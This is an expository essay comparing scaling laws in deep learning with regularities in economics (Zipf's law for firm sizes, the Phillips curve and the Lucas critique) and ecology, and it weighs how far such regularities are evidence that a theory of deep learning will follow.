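
P(S > s) ∝ 1/s^ζ, with ζ = 1.059

When the exponent ζ is 1, economists call the power law Zipf's law, after a linguist who studied the same pattern in word frequencies. Doubling s then halves the number of firms larger than s.

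Axtell sorted the firms into 13 size classes, each about three times as wide as the one before. *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (Axtell 2001), an earlier version of the paper, reports 190,236 firms with 41 to 121 employees, 53,513 with 122 to 364, 14,903 with 365 to 1,093, and 4,909 with 1,094 to 3,280. The number falls by a factor of between 3.0 and 3.6 at each step, and an exponent of 1.059 gives a factor of 3.2. On logarithmic axes, a straight line accounted for 99.3% of the variation (R-squared) among the 13 points.

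The pattern did not depend much on how Axtell measured size. In the earlier version, the slope was 1.04 when he used revenue instead of employees, and 0.96 when he added 15.5 million businesses with no employees, most of them run by one person. Data from 1992 gave similar results.

### How random growth produces a power law

*Power Laws in Economics and Finance* (Gabaix, 2008) explains such distributions by random growth. Suppose that a firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size, so a firm with 10,000 employees is as likely to grow by a fifth in a year as one with ten. Under this assumption alone, firm sizes spread out further every year and have a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A stable power law also requires something that stops firms from becoming too small, such as a fixed cost that a tiny firm couldn't pay.

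A simple model shows why. Every year, each firm doubles in size with probability 1/3 or halves with probability 2/3, except that a firm of size 1 stays at 1 instead of halving. The possible sizes are then 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Let n(s) be the number of firms of size s. The distribution is steady when as many firms move up from s to 2s as move down from 2s to s:

(1/3)·n(s) = (2/3)·n(2s), so n(2s) = n(s)/2

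Each doubling of size halves the number of firms, which is Zipf's law.

Let γ be the factor by which a firm's size changes in a year, relative to the average size of all firms. In general, the exponent is the positive number ζ for which the average of γ^ζ is 1. In the model above, the average of γ is (1/3)·2 + (2/3)·(1/2) = 1, so ζ is 1. The exponent is also 1 if firms instead multiply their size by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, even though they grow quite differently. If the probability of doubling in the first model were 0.3 instead of 1/3, the exponent would be 1.22.

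This also explains why exponents near 1 are common. The average relative size can't change, so if the lower limit affects only a small part of the distribution, the average of γ for the other firms must be close to 1. When growth is continuous, the exponent is

ζ = 1 / (1 − m)

where m is the lower limit divided by the average size. If the limit is a twentieth of the average, ζ is about 1.05, and if it is half the average, ζ is 2. Gabaix compares the result to the central limit theorem, which explains why the sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve almost regardless of how each of them is distributed.

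This is a theoretical success, since it derives both the power law and its exponent from a few assumptions. But because so few details matter, the distribution reveals little about how firms work. Axtell complained in the earlier version of his paper that random-growth models contain no economic variables. *Firm Sizes* (Axtell 2006) compares one such model with real firms and finds that the real firms' sizes fluctuate quite differently from the model's. *On the Emergence of Zipfian Size Distributions*, by Axtell and Guerrero, obtains an exponent of 1 from another mechanism. In its model, workers move between firms, so one firm's gain is another's loss, and the moves tend to favour larger firms.

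Gabaix notes that Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War largely returned to their earlier sizes. This is also a problem for the theory, because if growth were purely random, a city that lost half its population would have no tendency to recover. He also accepts that economists still have to explain why growth would be proportional to size. One possibility is that large and small firms turn extra labour and materials into output about equally well.

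### Testing for a power law

Data can look straight on logarithmic axes without following a power law. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three plots looked roughly straight. A high R-squared doesn't rule out the other distributions, because a line can account for most of the variation even when the data don't follow a power law. Fitting a line can also give the wrong exponent. In one test on artificial data with a true exponent of 2.5, several standard ways of fitting a line gave 1.5 or less.

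Clauset and colleagues recommend a test with three steps. Most real distributions follow a power law only above some minimum size, if at all, so the researcher first estimates this minimum, x_min, and then the exponent. For continuous data, with n values x₁, x₂ and so on above the minimum, the best estimate is

ζ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

Next, the researcher generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and measures how far each one departs from its own best fit. If at most 10% of them depart further than the real data, the researcher rules out the power law. Finally, the researcher checks whether another distribution, such as a lognormal, fits the real data as well or better. This step matters because a small data set can easily pass the second step by chance.

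They applied this test to 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws. Seven failed, including the fortunes of the 400 richest Americans, even though power laws entered economics through Vilfredo Pareto's work on income and wealth in the 1890s. The populations of American cities passed, but a lognormal distribution fitted them about equally well. Only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* were fitted well by a power law and by none of the alternative distributions.

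Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018) ran a similar test of Axtell's result in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*. They repeated his straight-line fit on Census data and got almost the same exponent, 1.057. They then estimated the exponent from individual firms instead of 13 size classes. A true power law would have the same exponent whatever the minimum firm size, but their estimate was about 0.6 for all firms, 1.12 for firms with at least 50 employees, 1.01 for those with at least 500 and 1.23 for those with at least 10,000. A lognormal fitted better than a power law except when the minimum was between about 25 and 300 employees.

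The power law is furthest off for small firms. Axtell's exponent implies that 82% of firms have fewer than five employees, but the real figure was 55%. The lognormal gets this share right but greatly understates employment at large firms. It implies that firms with at least 10,000 employees account for 0.2% of all jobs, while the real figure was 25% and Axtell's exponent gives 37%. *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (Kondo, Lewis and Stella, 2023) concludes that the product of a lognormal quantity and one that follows a power law, with an exponent clearly different from 1, describes firm sizes better.

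The exact shape of the distribution of firm sizes matters for some purposes. Economists used to assume that good and bad luck at millions of firms would cancel out. When the largest firms aren't too dominant, fluctuations in the whole economy shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of firms. Under Zipf's law they shrink only as 1/ln N. For five million firms, these factors are about 1/2,200 and 1/15. Gabaix estimated that shocks to individual large firms cause about a third of the fluctuations in American output. That estimate doesn't require Zipf's law to be exact, since the sales of the 50 largest firms equal about a quarter of the country's output.

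### The Phillips curve

Governments want to know how a policy change would affect the economy, and a distribution of firm sizes is little help with that. The Phillips curve seemed much more useful. In 1958 the economist Bill Phillips showed that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low, using almost a century of data. Others soon drew similar curves for prices, and in 1960 Samuelson and Robert Solow described the American version as a menu of choices between inflation and unemployment. The next few years seemed to fit the curve, as unemployment in the United States fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969 while inflation rose from 1% to over 5%. But in 1975, both were above 8%.

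Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had warned in the late 1960s that the relation would not last if governments tried to exploit it. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), a post on the economist David Glasner's blog Uneasy Money, credits their argument with motivating the more general one, now known as the Lucas critique, that Robert Lucas made in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

Lucas imagined suppliers in many separate markets. Each sees the price of its own product immediately but doesn't yet know what is happening to prices elsewhere. If its price goes up, demand for its product may have risen, which would make it worth producing more. Or all prices may be rising together, in which case the supplier gains nothing by working harder. Suppliers can't tell these cases apart, so they respond partly to both. Output therefore rises above its normal level only when prices rise more than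 people expected:

y = b·(π − πᵉ)

Here y is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and b measures how strongly output responds.

Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for many years, so people expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal, and in a year with none it is 1% below. An economist who fits a line to these years and leaves out expectations will find a perfect relation:

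y = 0.5·π − 1

According to this line, 6% inflation would keep output 2% above normal. The government raises inflation to 6%, and in the first year this works. But people then come to expect 6%, and output returns to normal, because 0.5·(6 − 6) = 0, while inflation stays at 6%. To keep output 2% above normal, the government would have to raise inflation to 10%, then 14%, and so on. If it went back to 2% instead, output would be 2% below normal until people came to expect 2% again.

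The fitted line described the past correctly, and more data from the same period would have made it look more reliable. The relation was also more than a coincidence, because surprise inflation did raise output. In Woodward's terms, the relation was invariant under occasional surprises but not under a lasting change of policy.

The slope b can change too. In Lucas's model it is

b = β·τ² / (σ² + τ²)

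where τ² is the variance of individual prices relative to the general level, σ² is the variance of the general level itself, and β measures how strongly suppliers respond when they know that their own product has become more valuable. If β is 1 and the two variances are equal, b is 0.5. If an erratic policy makes σ² three times as large, b falls to 0.25, because suppliers have more reason to blame a price rise on general inflation. Lucas had already compared 18 countries in 1973. In Argentina and Paraguay, where demand was the most volatile, increases in demand raised prices but hardly affected output. So his model accounted for the Phillips curve and also predicted some of the conditions under which it would fail, which a list of regularities could not do.

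### Forecasting and changing policy

Lucas accepted that the large statistical models of the time forecast the economy well over short periods, but he argued that this was no evidence they could predict the effects of a new policy. The models could forecast next year's output quite well while policy stayed roughly the same, because people's expectations usually change slowly and forecasters kept adjusting their equations to match recent errors. Forecasters also rarely used data from before 1947, although more data should have improved their estimates if the relations were fixed.

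The errors can be large when policy changes. One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that invest in equipment. Economists had estimated its effect by assuming that firms regarded any change in tax as permanent. But governments often offer such credits temporarily to stimulate the economy, and a firm that expects a credit to end has good reason to invest before it does. Lucas considered a credit that was typically unavailable for five years and then available for one. In his calculation, the credit's effect on investment was about 4.5 times what the standard method implied, and about 7 times in an extreme case. He thought the real ratio would probably be somewhat smaller, because his calculation assumed that firms adjust fully within a year.

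### Models built on preferences and technology

The obvious response is to base models on things that policy doesn't change. In the Phillips curve example, expected inflation and the variance of prices depend on policy, but β depends on how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to work more today and less tomorrow. Lucas expected β to be reasonably stable over time and between countries at a similar level of development. An economist who knew β and the new policy could work out what people would come to expect, and so predict the new curve instead of extending the old one.

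This works only if people understand the policy. Lucas believed that economists could assess steady, well-understood rules, such as a tax cut that takes effect automatically in every recession. He saw no reason to hope they could accurately forecast the effects of one-off measures, because nobody can say what people will expect afterwards.

Models of this kind became standard in academic macroeconomics, and many central banks now use them, though their record is mixed. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) disputes the claim that these models escape Lucas's argument by relying only on tastes, technology and resources. Many of them use theorems about ideal competitive markets to represent the whole economy by the plan of one imaginary household. This household's preferences stand in for those of millions of people, so they may change when a policy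 moves income from one group to another, even if no individual's preferences change.

There is also direct evidence that some supposedly fixed quantities change. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez estimated a model of this kind on American data in 2007 and allowed its parameters to vary over time. The parameters describing how firms set prices changed with inflation, although the model's builders had treated them as constants. Lucas had found this kind of instability in the older models. The approach still has value, because a model that includes expectations can at least avoid the mistake in the Phillips curve example. But economists still have to test whether a parameter they call "technology" is invariant.

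Some relations that involve policy are stable. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that doubling the money supply should eventually double prices, and Gabaix considers this one of the first nontrivial empirical successes in economics. But the relation leaves open how long prices take to change and what happens to jobs in the meantime, which is what a government usually wants to know. Economists have found their most accurate regularities in distributions, such as the sizes of firms, which result from millions of separate decisions and which no government sets directly. The relations that a government would most like to use are more fragile, because people change their behaviour once they expect the government to use them.

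## What sets deep learning apart from ecology and economics

Deep learning differs from ecology and economics in how much control researchers have over what they study. They can build a network to order, change one thing about it and train it again, while ecologists and economists mostly have to work with the forests and economies that exist. The smooth curves found in deep learning also appear in economics. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) fits a separate power law to each of several network designs, and every fit has an R-squared of at least 0.98, while Axtell's line through the sizes of American firms had an R-squared of 0.993. Ecology has recurring parts too, since lizards on separate Caribbean islands evolved the same body types.

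| | Deep learning | Ecology | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations of motion | Programmers write the training rule themselves | Nobody has exact rules for how an animal or plant behaves | Nobody has exact rules for how people and firms decide |
| Complete measurement | Researchers can record every parameter, gradient and loss | Ecologists sample some species in some places | Governments count firms and prices, but expectations are hard to observe |
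| Cheap controlled repetition | Easy for small networks, rare for the largest | Easy for bacteria in flasks, hard for lakes, impossible for continents | Possible with small groups of people, impossible with national economies |
| Prediction before a system is built | Forecasts of loss can be within 1% under a fixed recipe; forecasts of abilities are worse | Possible for a few single species, such as the grey partridge, but rarely for a whole community | Fairly good over short periods if policy stays the same, poor for a new policy |
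| Stability under intervention | Good for changes in size and amount of data, disputed for changes in design and training method | The direction of many effects is stable, but their size is less so | The Phillips curve broke down; the long-run link between money and prices has held up better |

### Relations an experimenter can use

A scaling law relates a model's loss to quantities that an experimenter sets, such as the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Zipf's law for firms only describes how many firms of each size exist, so nobody can use it to predict what would happen if a firm doubled its staff or a government broke up the largest firms. Kleiber's law does relate two quantities, an animal's metabolic rate and its body mass, but nobody can change an animal's mass substantially and leave everything else about it unchanged.

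Surveys of networks can be just as misleading. Suppose someone compares two language models that other people trained. One has a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text, and the other has ten times as many of each. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the models' predicted losses are 2.58 and 2.13. Someone who looked only at size would attribute the whole drop of 0.45 to the extra parameters. In a controlled experiment that kept the training text at 20 billion tokens, the extra parameters would lower the loss by only 0.19.

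Ecologists can sometimes run such experiments. In the 1970s Daniel Simberloff cut away parts of small mangrove islands off Florida and found that the number of species of insects and other arthropods fell. This is much better evidence about the effect of area than a comparison of islands that also differ in age, height and distance from the mainland. But each island took a lot of work, and the experiment would be impossible on an island as large as Cuba.

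Some of deep learning's regularities also come from surveys. One is that better language models represent things more like image networks do. Most of the evidence for this comes from models that companies and universities had already released. These models differ in size, data and training method at once, and an experimenter can't directly set how good a model is. This regularity therefore has much the same weakness as the distribution of firm sizes, at least until someone trains models specifically to test it.

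### What the known equations provide

Physicists have known the equations for the flow of ordinary fluids since the nineteenth century, but they still can't follow every swirl in a turbulent river. Meteorologists use versions of the same equations, but their detailed forecasts are of little use beyond about two weeks, because small errors in measuring today's weather keep growing. If the errors double every two days, measuring the weather twice as accurately extends the forecast by only two days.

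Knowing the equations of training may help even less with prediction than knowing the equations of weather. A computer can use the weather equations to calculate tomorrow's weather before tomorrow comes. But calculating every step of a network's training is the same as training it, and takes as much time and computation. The equations of training therefore help with prediction only if theorists can find a way to work out the result without calculating every step.

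Sometimes they can. Simon and colleagues mention one from fluid flow, the Reynolds number:

Re = ρvd/μ

Here ρ is the fluid's density, v its speed, d the width of the pipe and μ the fluid's viscosity. Water moving at 5 centimetres per second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 1,000 and flows smoothly. At ten times the speed, the number is 10,000 and the flow is turbulent. An engineer can use the Reynolds number to predict the kind of flow without solving the equations in detail.

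Training has a similar shortcut. Suppose there is one parameter θ and the loss is λθ²/2, where λ measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope is λθ, so with a learning rate of η each step gives

θ(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)·θ(t)

If η is 0.1 and λ is 15, each step multiplies θ by −0.5, so it overshoots zero but ends up closer. If λ is 25, each step multiplies θ by −1.5 and takes it further away. The boundary is at λ = 2/η, which here is 20. When researchers train real networks using all the data at every step, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there, so an experimenter can choose η and predict where the curvature will settle. Theorists can also explain why training doesn't diverge at that point: the overshooting pushes the network towards parts of the loss that curve less. They can't yet fully explain why the curvature rises in ordinary networks.

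Another shortcut concerns batch size, the number of examples used at each step. With plain gradient descent, one can often double the batch size and the learning rate, take half as many steps, and get nearly the same training path. Theorists derived a different rule for optimizers that adjust the step for each parameter separately, where four times the batch size calls for only twice the learning rate. So they could use the known equations to work out how a regularity should change when the training method changes, which economists would like to be able to do when a policy changes.

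### The largest networks

Repeating a training run is cheap only for small networks. A leading company may spend more than a hundred million dollars on the computation for one large model, so it has little reason to train the same model ten times with different random starts. Leading companies also tend to keep the details of their models secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that it had predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But it did not disclose the model's size or give details of its training data, so outsiders could not check how far the forecast depended on those choices.

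Outsiders who study such models are in a position a little like that of macroeconomists. They have one history to study, most of the records are private, and nobody can rerun it with one thing changed. The advantages in the table apply in full to networks that a university can train, and to somewhat larger ones whose developers publish everything, such as the Delphi models. To judge whether the same regularities hold for the largest models, outsiders have to partly trust the companies.

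### Why large numbers of parts can behave simply

Control makes regularities easier to find and test, but it doesn't guarantee that simple ones exist. *How Are the Sciences of Complex Systems Possible?* (Strevens, 2005) asks why gases, ecosystems and societies often follow simple laws in aggregate even though their parts interact strongly.

If 1,000 rabbits each have a 25% chance of being eaten in a given month, about 750 survive. Half of these are female and have two young each, which brings the total to about 1,500. We can therefore predict that the population grows by about 50% a month without knowing which rabbits are eaten. Chance matters less in larger populations. The share eaten will typically differ from 25% by about four percentage points among 100 rabbits, but by only 0.4 points among 10,000.

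This calculation assumes that a rabbit's chance of dying depends only on facts about the whole population, such as the number of foxes, and not on details such as where the rabbit is sitting. It also assumes that the deaths are statistically independent, so that learning of one rabbit's death doesn't change the probability of another's. Both assumptions look false. A rabbit beside a fox's den is in more danger than one across the valley, and a fox that has just eaten one rabbit may leave the next alone.

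Strevens defends them with the example of a tossed coin. If the coin spins for half a second, one extra rotation per second adds half a turn and changes heads to tails. The possible speeds therefore divide into narrow bands that alternate between heads and tails. People's tosses vary by more than the width of a band, so almost any smooth spread of speeds gives heads about half the time, whoever tosses the coin. Strevens calls this microconstancy. It usually holds even if two coins collide in mid-air, because the collision changes the speeds almost linearly over a very small range.

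Strevens thinks a rabbit's life is similar. Tiny differences in where the animals start can decide whether a rabbit lives, so over a month the effects of starting position get thoroughly mixed. This sensitivity makes the population's growth predictable, even though it also makes any one rabbit's fate unpredictable.

It is less clear how well this works for real animals. Strevens considers only simple ecosystems, such as one predator and one prey, and says that applying part of the argument to them is largely a matter of faith. Strevens gives the detailed case in the 2003 book *Bigger than Chaos*, but Schwarz, in *Notes on Strevens, Bigger than Chaos*, finds the book's derivation for rabbits sketchy. Schwarz doubts that such a derivation is possible even in principle, because rabbits obey no precise laws and no ecosystem is completely isolated. Still, Schwarz points out that a model that treats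 rabbits as independent can capture the main patterns even if they are only roughly independent.

### Whether a network's weights qualify

The weights of a trained network fit these assumptions badly. Strevens has in mind parts that mostly behave independently and interact only occasionally. During training, the change to each weight at every step depends on many of the others. The weights are usually drawn independently at random, but training makes them depend on one another. In the two-weight network described earlier, weights that start out equal stay equal throughout training, so the value of one gives the exact value of the other.

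A trained network stores what it has learned in the arrangement of its weights, and averaging the weights discards that arrangement. In a gas, by contrast, two identical molecules could swap velocities without changing the temperature or pressure. If someone shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network, the network would lose nearly everything it had learned, even though the average and spread of the weights would stay the same.

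Other parts of a network may fit Strevens's assumptions better. In a very wide network, each unit contributes only a little to the output. When theorists let the width go to infinity, they can describe a layer by the distribution of its units instead of listing each one. In some simple networks, each unit then responds only to this distribution, much as a rabbit's chances of survival depend on the number of foxes. This is close to what Strevens assumes. With suitable starting weights, such a network still learns features. Nobody has shown that practical language models are close enough to this limit for it to explain their behaviour.

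The relevant parts might also be the patterns in the data. Many small jumps in learning could add up to a smooth loss curve, much as many rabbits' lives add up to smooth population growth. But the patterns would have to be fairly independent, and many probably aren't. For example, a network can hardly learn to translate legal French before it has learned any French.

### Why physics is simpler

*Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) attributes the success of physics to how few numbers its theories need. Suppose 20 tiny magnets can each point up or down. If every possible group of two or more had its own interaction, a physicist would have to measure 2²⁰ − 21 strengths, or about a million. If the magnets interacted only in pairs, there would be 190. If they stood in a line and interacted only with their neighbours, there would be 19. If all neighbouring pairs also interacted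 equally strongly, a physicist could measure one strength and predict the rest.

Real physical theories also need fewer numbers, because things mostly affect their immediate surroundings and the laws are the same on the moon as on Earth. In an ordinary network, by contrast, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and each connection has its own weight. Some image networks need fewer weights because they use the same ones at every position in the picture, but even they have different weights for different features.

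Ecology lacks the same advantages. Any species in a community may affect many others, each by a different amount, and Lawton's main difficulty was that these amounts change from place to place. So deep learning looks more like ecology than physics when judged by its individual parts.

Roberts thinks that the weights are the wrong quantities to look at. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, which take up about 700 gigabytes. Someone who had them all could find no better way to predict the model's output than to run the model. So complete measurement helps much less than it seems to unless one knows what to calculate from the measurements.

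Roberts proposes describing a network by how its outputs for different inputs vary together, averaged over the random starting weights. For 100 inputs, a fully general description of this kind needs about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, numbers. For an infinitely wide network set up in the usual way, it is enough to describe pairs of inputs, which takes about 100², or 10,000, numbers. But such a network learns no new representations, so Roberts adds a correction for finite width, which involves groups of four inputs and takes about 100⁴, or 100 million, numbers. The size of the correction depends on the network's depth divided by its width. If this ratio is too small, the network hardly learns representations, and if it is too large, random variation between networks becomes excessive.

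This is a real simplification, and physicists have long used similar methods. But it describes the average of many networks, not a single one, and the fourth power of a modern training set's size is enormous. It also doesn't explain the structure of the data, without which learning would be hopeless. Even nine dots, each black or white, can form 512 pictures, and there are about 10¹⁵⁴ ways to sort those pictures into two groups.

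### Changes of recipe

A laboratory fits its scaling law under one recipe, a particular combination of design, optimizer, training schedule and data. When the laboratory changes the recipe, the old constants may no longer apply, much as the Phillips curve stopped holding under a new policy.

*Coupled Scaling* (2026) collects examples in which the choice of network affected scaling. When a molecule turns, the forces between its atoms turn with it, and building this into networks that predict those forces changed their scaling exponents for size, data and computation. In some simplified problems, networks that learned features had better exponents than networks with fixed features, but only on the harder tasks. Among language models, the ranking of designs changed as the models grew.

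Such a change in ranking can lead developers to choose the wrong recipe. Suppose that the loss above the floor is x^(−0.30) with an old recipe and 1.2·x^(−0.33) with a new one, where x is the size of a network relative to the smallest one tested. At 100 times the smallest size, these losses are 0.251 and 0.263, so the old recipe looks better. The curves cross at about 440 times the smallest size. At 10,000 times, the losses are 0.063 and 0.057, so the new recipe's loss is about 9% lower.

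Researchers disagree about how common this is. Even *Neural Scaling Universality*, which gives fixed exponents for current language models, allows that a large enough change of recipe might lead to better ones. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that exponents seem to depend more on the data than on details of a network's design, and that no theory yet predicts how they vary with the training method. The data are also part of the recipe, and according to Han and colleagues, early work found that lower-quality data hardly changed the exponents, while later work found that scaling differs with data quality. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that the power-law form may itself partly result from fitting too restrictive a formula.

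Deep learning differs from economic policy in two ways. The people whose behavior produces the Phillips curve form expectations about policy, but a network has no expectations about what anyone plans to do. A new recipe is more like the hill in Haavelmo's example of the accelerator pedal, because it changes the conditions under which the old curve held. Developers can also test a new recipe on small networks first and fit a new curve, whereas a central bank can't try out a policy on a small copy of the country.

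Developers react to scaling laws, as when several laboratories built oversized models after 2020. This changed which models existed, but not the loss a given model would reach with a given amount of text.

### Trends over time

People often discuss AI's progress over time alongside scaling laws, since both can look like steady lines on a chart. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one scale. Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Among non-reasoning models, the best score had risen by only 6 points a year.

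Neither rate accurately predicted later scores. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and at 6 points a year the best score would have reached about 148 by November 2026. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, and at 14 points a year from there the best score would have reached about 167. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which the faster trend would have reached about half a year later. The date of the earlier acceleration is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024, before the first reasoning models came out.

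Such a trend describes an industry, just as growth in output describes an economy. It depends on how much companies spend, how many chips they can buy and what their researchers invent. A trained network doesn't improve because a year has passed, and nobody can change the date while holding everything else constant. A change in the trend's pace is therefore no evidence against the scaling laws for loss, and a long steady trend would not be much evidence for them.

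Here the comparison with economic policy is closer, because people do react to the measurements. Companies want high scores on well-known tests and may train their models with those tests in mind, which could weaken the link between scores and usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the index and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This shows that a record score isn't always enough to judge how well a model does a particular job, though it doesn't show that anyone trained for the tests.

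### An unruly middle level

Lawton argued that ecology is least predictable at the level between single populations and large regions. Neural networks may have a similar middle level, between single neurons with clear functions and the smooth loss curve. This level contains circuits, representations and the ability to do particular tasks, which are all harder to predict than the loss.

The analogy with ecology is imperfect because individual neurons, the lowest level of a network, are less orderly than the populations Lawton described. Even language models that differ only in their random initialization have few matching neurons.

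Lawton's advice to concentrate on large-scale patterns would suit someone who wants to predict loss, but most people who worry about what a chatbot will do need to understand the intermediate scale of features and circuits. Simon and colleagues accept that the study of features and circuits is still mainly qualitative, because properties such as being a cat are hard to define mathematically.

Deep learning researchers can at least repeat their experiments at this level. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on one task, and Zhong and colleagues varied a network's design to see when its solution changed. Lawton could not rerun the years at Skipwith Common without the ants. If ecologists could run such experiments on communities, they might be able to say which circumstances matter and by how much. So far, deep learning researchers have run them mostly on networks far smaller than the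 ones people use.

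## How far a regularity supports the hope of a theory

Researchers can test deep learning's regularities far more easily than ecologists and economists can test theirs. But even a thoroughly tested regularity isn't a theory. The less often regularities occur in subjects that never get a theory, the more a regularity in deep learning should raise our confidence that a theory will come.

### Weighing a regularity as evidence

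Let T be the claim that a subject will get a theory, and R the observation that it has smooth regularities. The odds of T are the probability that T is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, gives the odds after someone observes R:

odds after = odds before × P(R if T is true) / P(R if T is false)

If R is equally likely either way, the odds stay the same, however striking R looks.

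Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 200 subjects will eventually get a theory, and that smooth regularities turn up in 95 of those 100 and in 70 of the other 100. Of the 165 subjects with regularities, 95 will get a theory. Learning that a subject has regularities should therefore raise someone's confidence that it will get a theory from 50% to about 58%. If regularities turned up in only 20 of the subjects that won't get a theory, that confidence should rise to about 83%.

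With rates of 95% and 70%, a lack of regularities would be much more informative than their presence. Only 35 of the 200 subjects lack them, and 5 of those will get a theory, so confidence would fall from 50% to 14%. If the real rates are close to these, the discovery of scaling laws removed a good reason to doubt that deep learning will get a theory, but it is only weak evidence that it will.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. At the same rates, someone who thought a theory 20% likely would move only to about 25%. Three independent regularities would move someone from 50% to 71%, but deep learning's regularities probably aren't independent. Smooth loss curves, similar representations and recurring features may all come partly from the structure of the same training data, so the third adds less than the first.

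Nobody has measured how often subjects without a unified theory have smooth regularities. Ecology and economics show that some do, but we can't estimate the rate from them, because people cite these two fields for having regularities and no such theory.

### Regularities that theories explained, and one that they didn't

In 1619 Johannes Kepler published a rule connecting a planet's distance from the Sun, a, with the time T it takes to go round. T² is proportional to a³. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and √(5.2³) is 11.9, which is the length of Jupiter's year in Earth years. Isaac Newton derived the rule in 1687. For a circular orbit, the Sun's pull on each kilogram of planet, GM/a², has to equal the acceleration that keeps the planet on its circle, 4π²a/T². Here M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant of nature. Rearranging gives

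T² = (4π²/GM)·a³

Newton's theory also showed that the constant depends on the mass at the centre, and that the rule can't be exact because the planets pull on one another.

Robert Boyle's law, that halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure, followed a similar course. Boyle published it in 1662, and in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained that moving particles with half the space hit the walls twice as often. In 1885 the schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of visible light that hydrogen gives off:

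λ = 364.6 nanometres × n²/(n² − 4)

Setting n to 3, 4, 5 and 6 gives 656, 486, 434 and 410 nanometres, which match the four visible lines. Balmer did not know why the formula worked. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, proportional to −1/n², and gives off light when it drops from one to another. Balmer's formula describes the drops to n = 2, and Bohr calculated its constant from the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant.

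The Titius-Bode rule looked just as promising. Johann Titius published it in 1766, and Johann Bode made it popular a few years later. It gives the distance of each planet from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, as

a = 0.4 + 0.3·2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. For Mercury one has to leave out the last term.

| Body | Rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
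| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found in 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Uranus (found in 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found in 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Titius published his rule for the planets' distances from the Sun before astronomers knew of Uranus or Ceres, and it gave the distances of both to within about 2%. A scaling law that passed two such tests would impress most people. But Neptune turned out to be much closer to the Sun than the rule implied, and no one has derived the formula from a theory. Planets that form too close together disturb one another's orbits, so we should expect some kind of spacing, but the particular numbers seem to be an accident of how this solar system formed.

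Kepler himself had a failure of this kind in 1596, when he tried to explain the spacing of the six known planets by fitting the five regular solids, such as the cube, between their spheres. He was at least as proud of this idea as of the laws that made him famous, so a discoverer's enthusiasm is a poor guide to whether a regularity will lead to a theory.

In hindsight, the range of cases a regularity covered was a better guide to whether a theory would follow than how well it fitted the data. Kepler's rule also held for Jupiter's moons, with a different constant, and others soon found formulas like Balmer's for other elements. The Titius-Bode rule described only one set of planets. The scaling laws hold for text, images and particle physics data, which is some reason to expect a theory behind them, though a few cases chosen in hindsight can't show that range is a reliable guide.

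A more accurate model can be a worse starting point for a theory. The blog post *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* recalls that Ptolemy's Earth-centred model, with its many adjustable circles, at first predicted the positions of the planets better than Copernicus's simpler Sun-centred model. But Kepler refined the simpler model, and Newton explained it. Similarly, the neural network that Hu and colleagues trained to extrapolate benchmark scores makes better forecasts than the fixed formulas, but it is hard to see how anyone could build a theory on it.

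The Titius-Bode rule also shows that an excellent theory can leave some regularities in its field unexplained. Newton's mechanics predicts a planet's path from its present position and velocity, but not how far from the Sun it formed. A theory of deep learning might likewise treat the scaling exponents of language models as numbers that depend on what people happened to write and that researchers have to measure.

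### What a fair sample would need

The eight precedents that Simon and colleagues list, including Kepler's and Boyle's laws, are all regularities that a theory later explained. In the example with 200 subjects, a list like this, however long it gets, helps us estimate the 95 but not the 70.

A fair sample would have to select regularities by how they looked when they were new, regardless of what became of them. It could consist, for example, of every quantitative regularity that a set of journals published in a given decade. The forgotten ones would be hard to find any other way, since textbooks mostly leave them out. The Titius-Bode rule is an exception because it became a famous curiosity.

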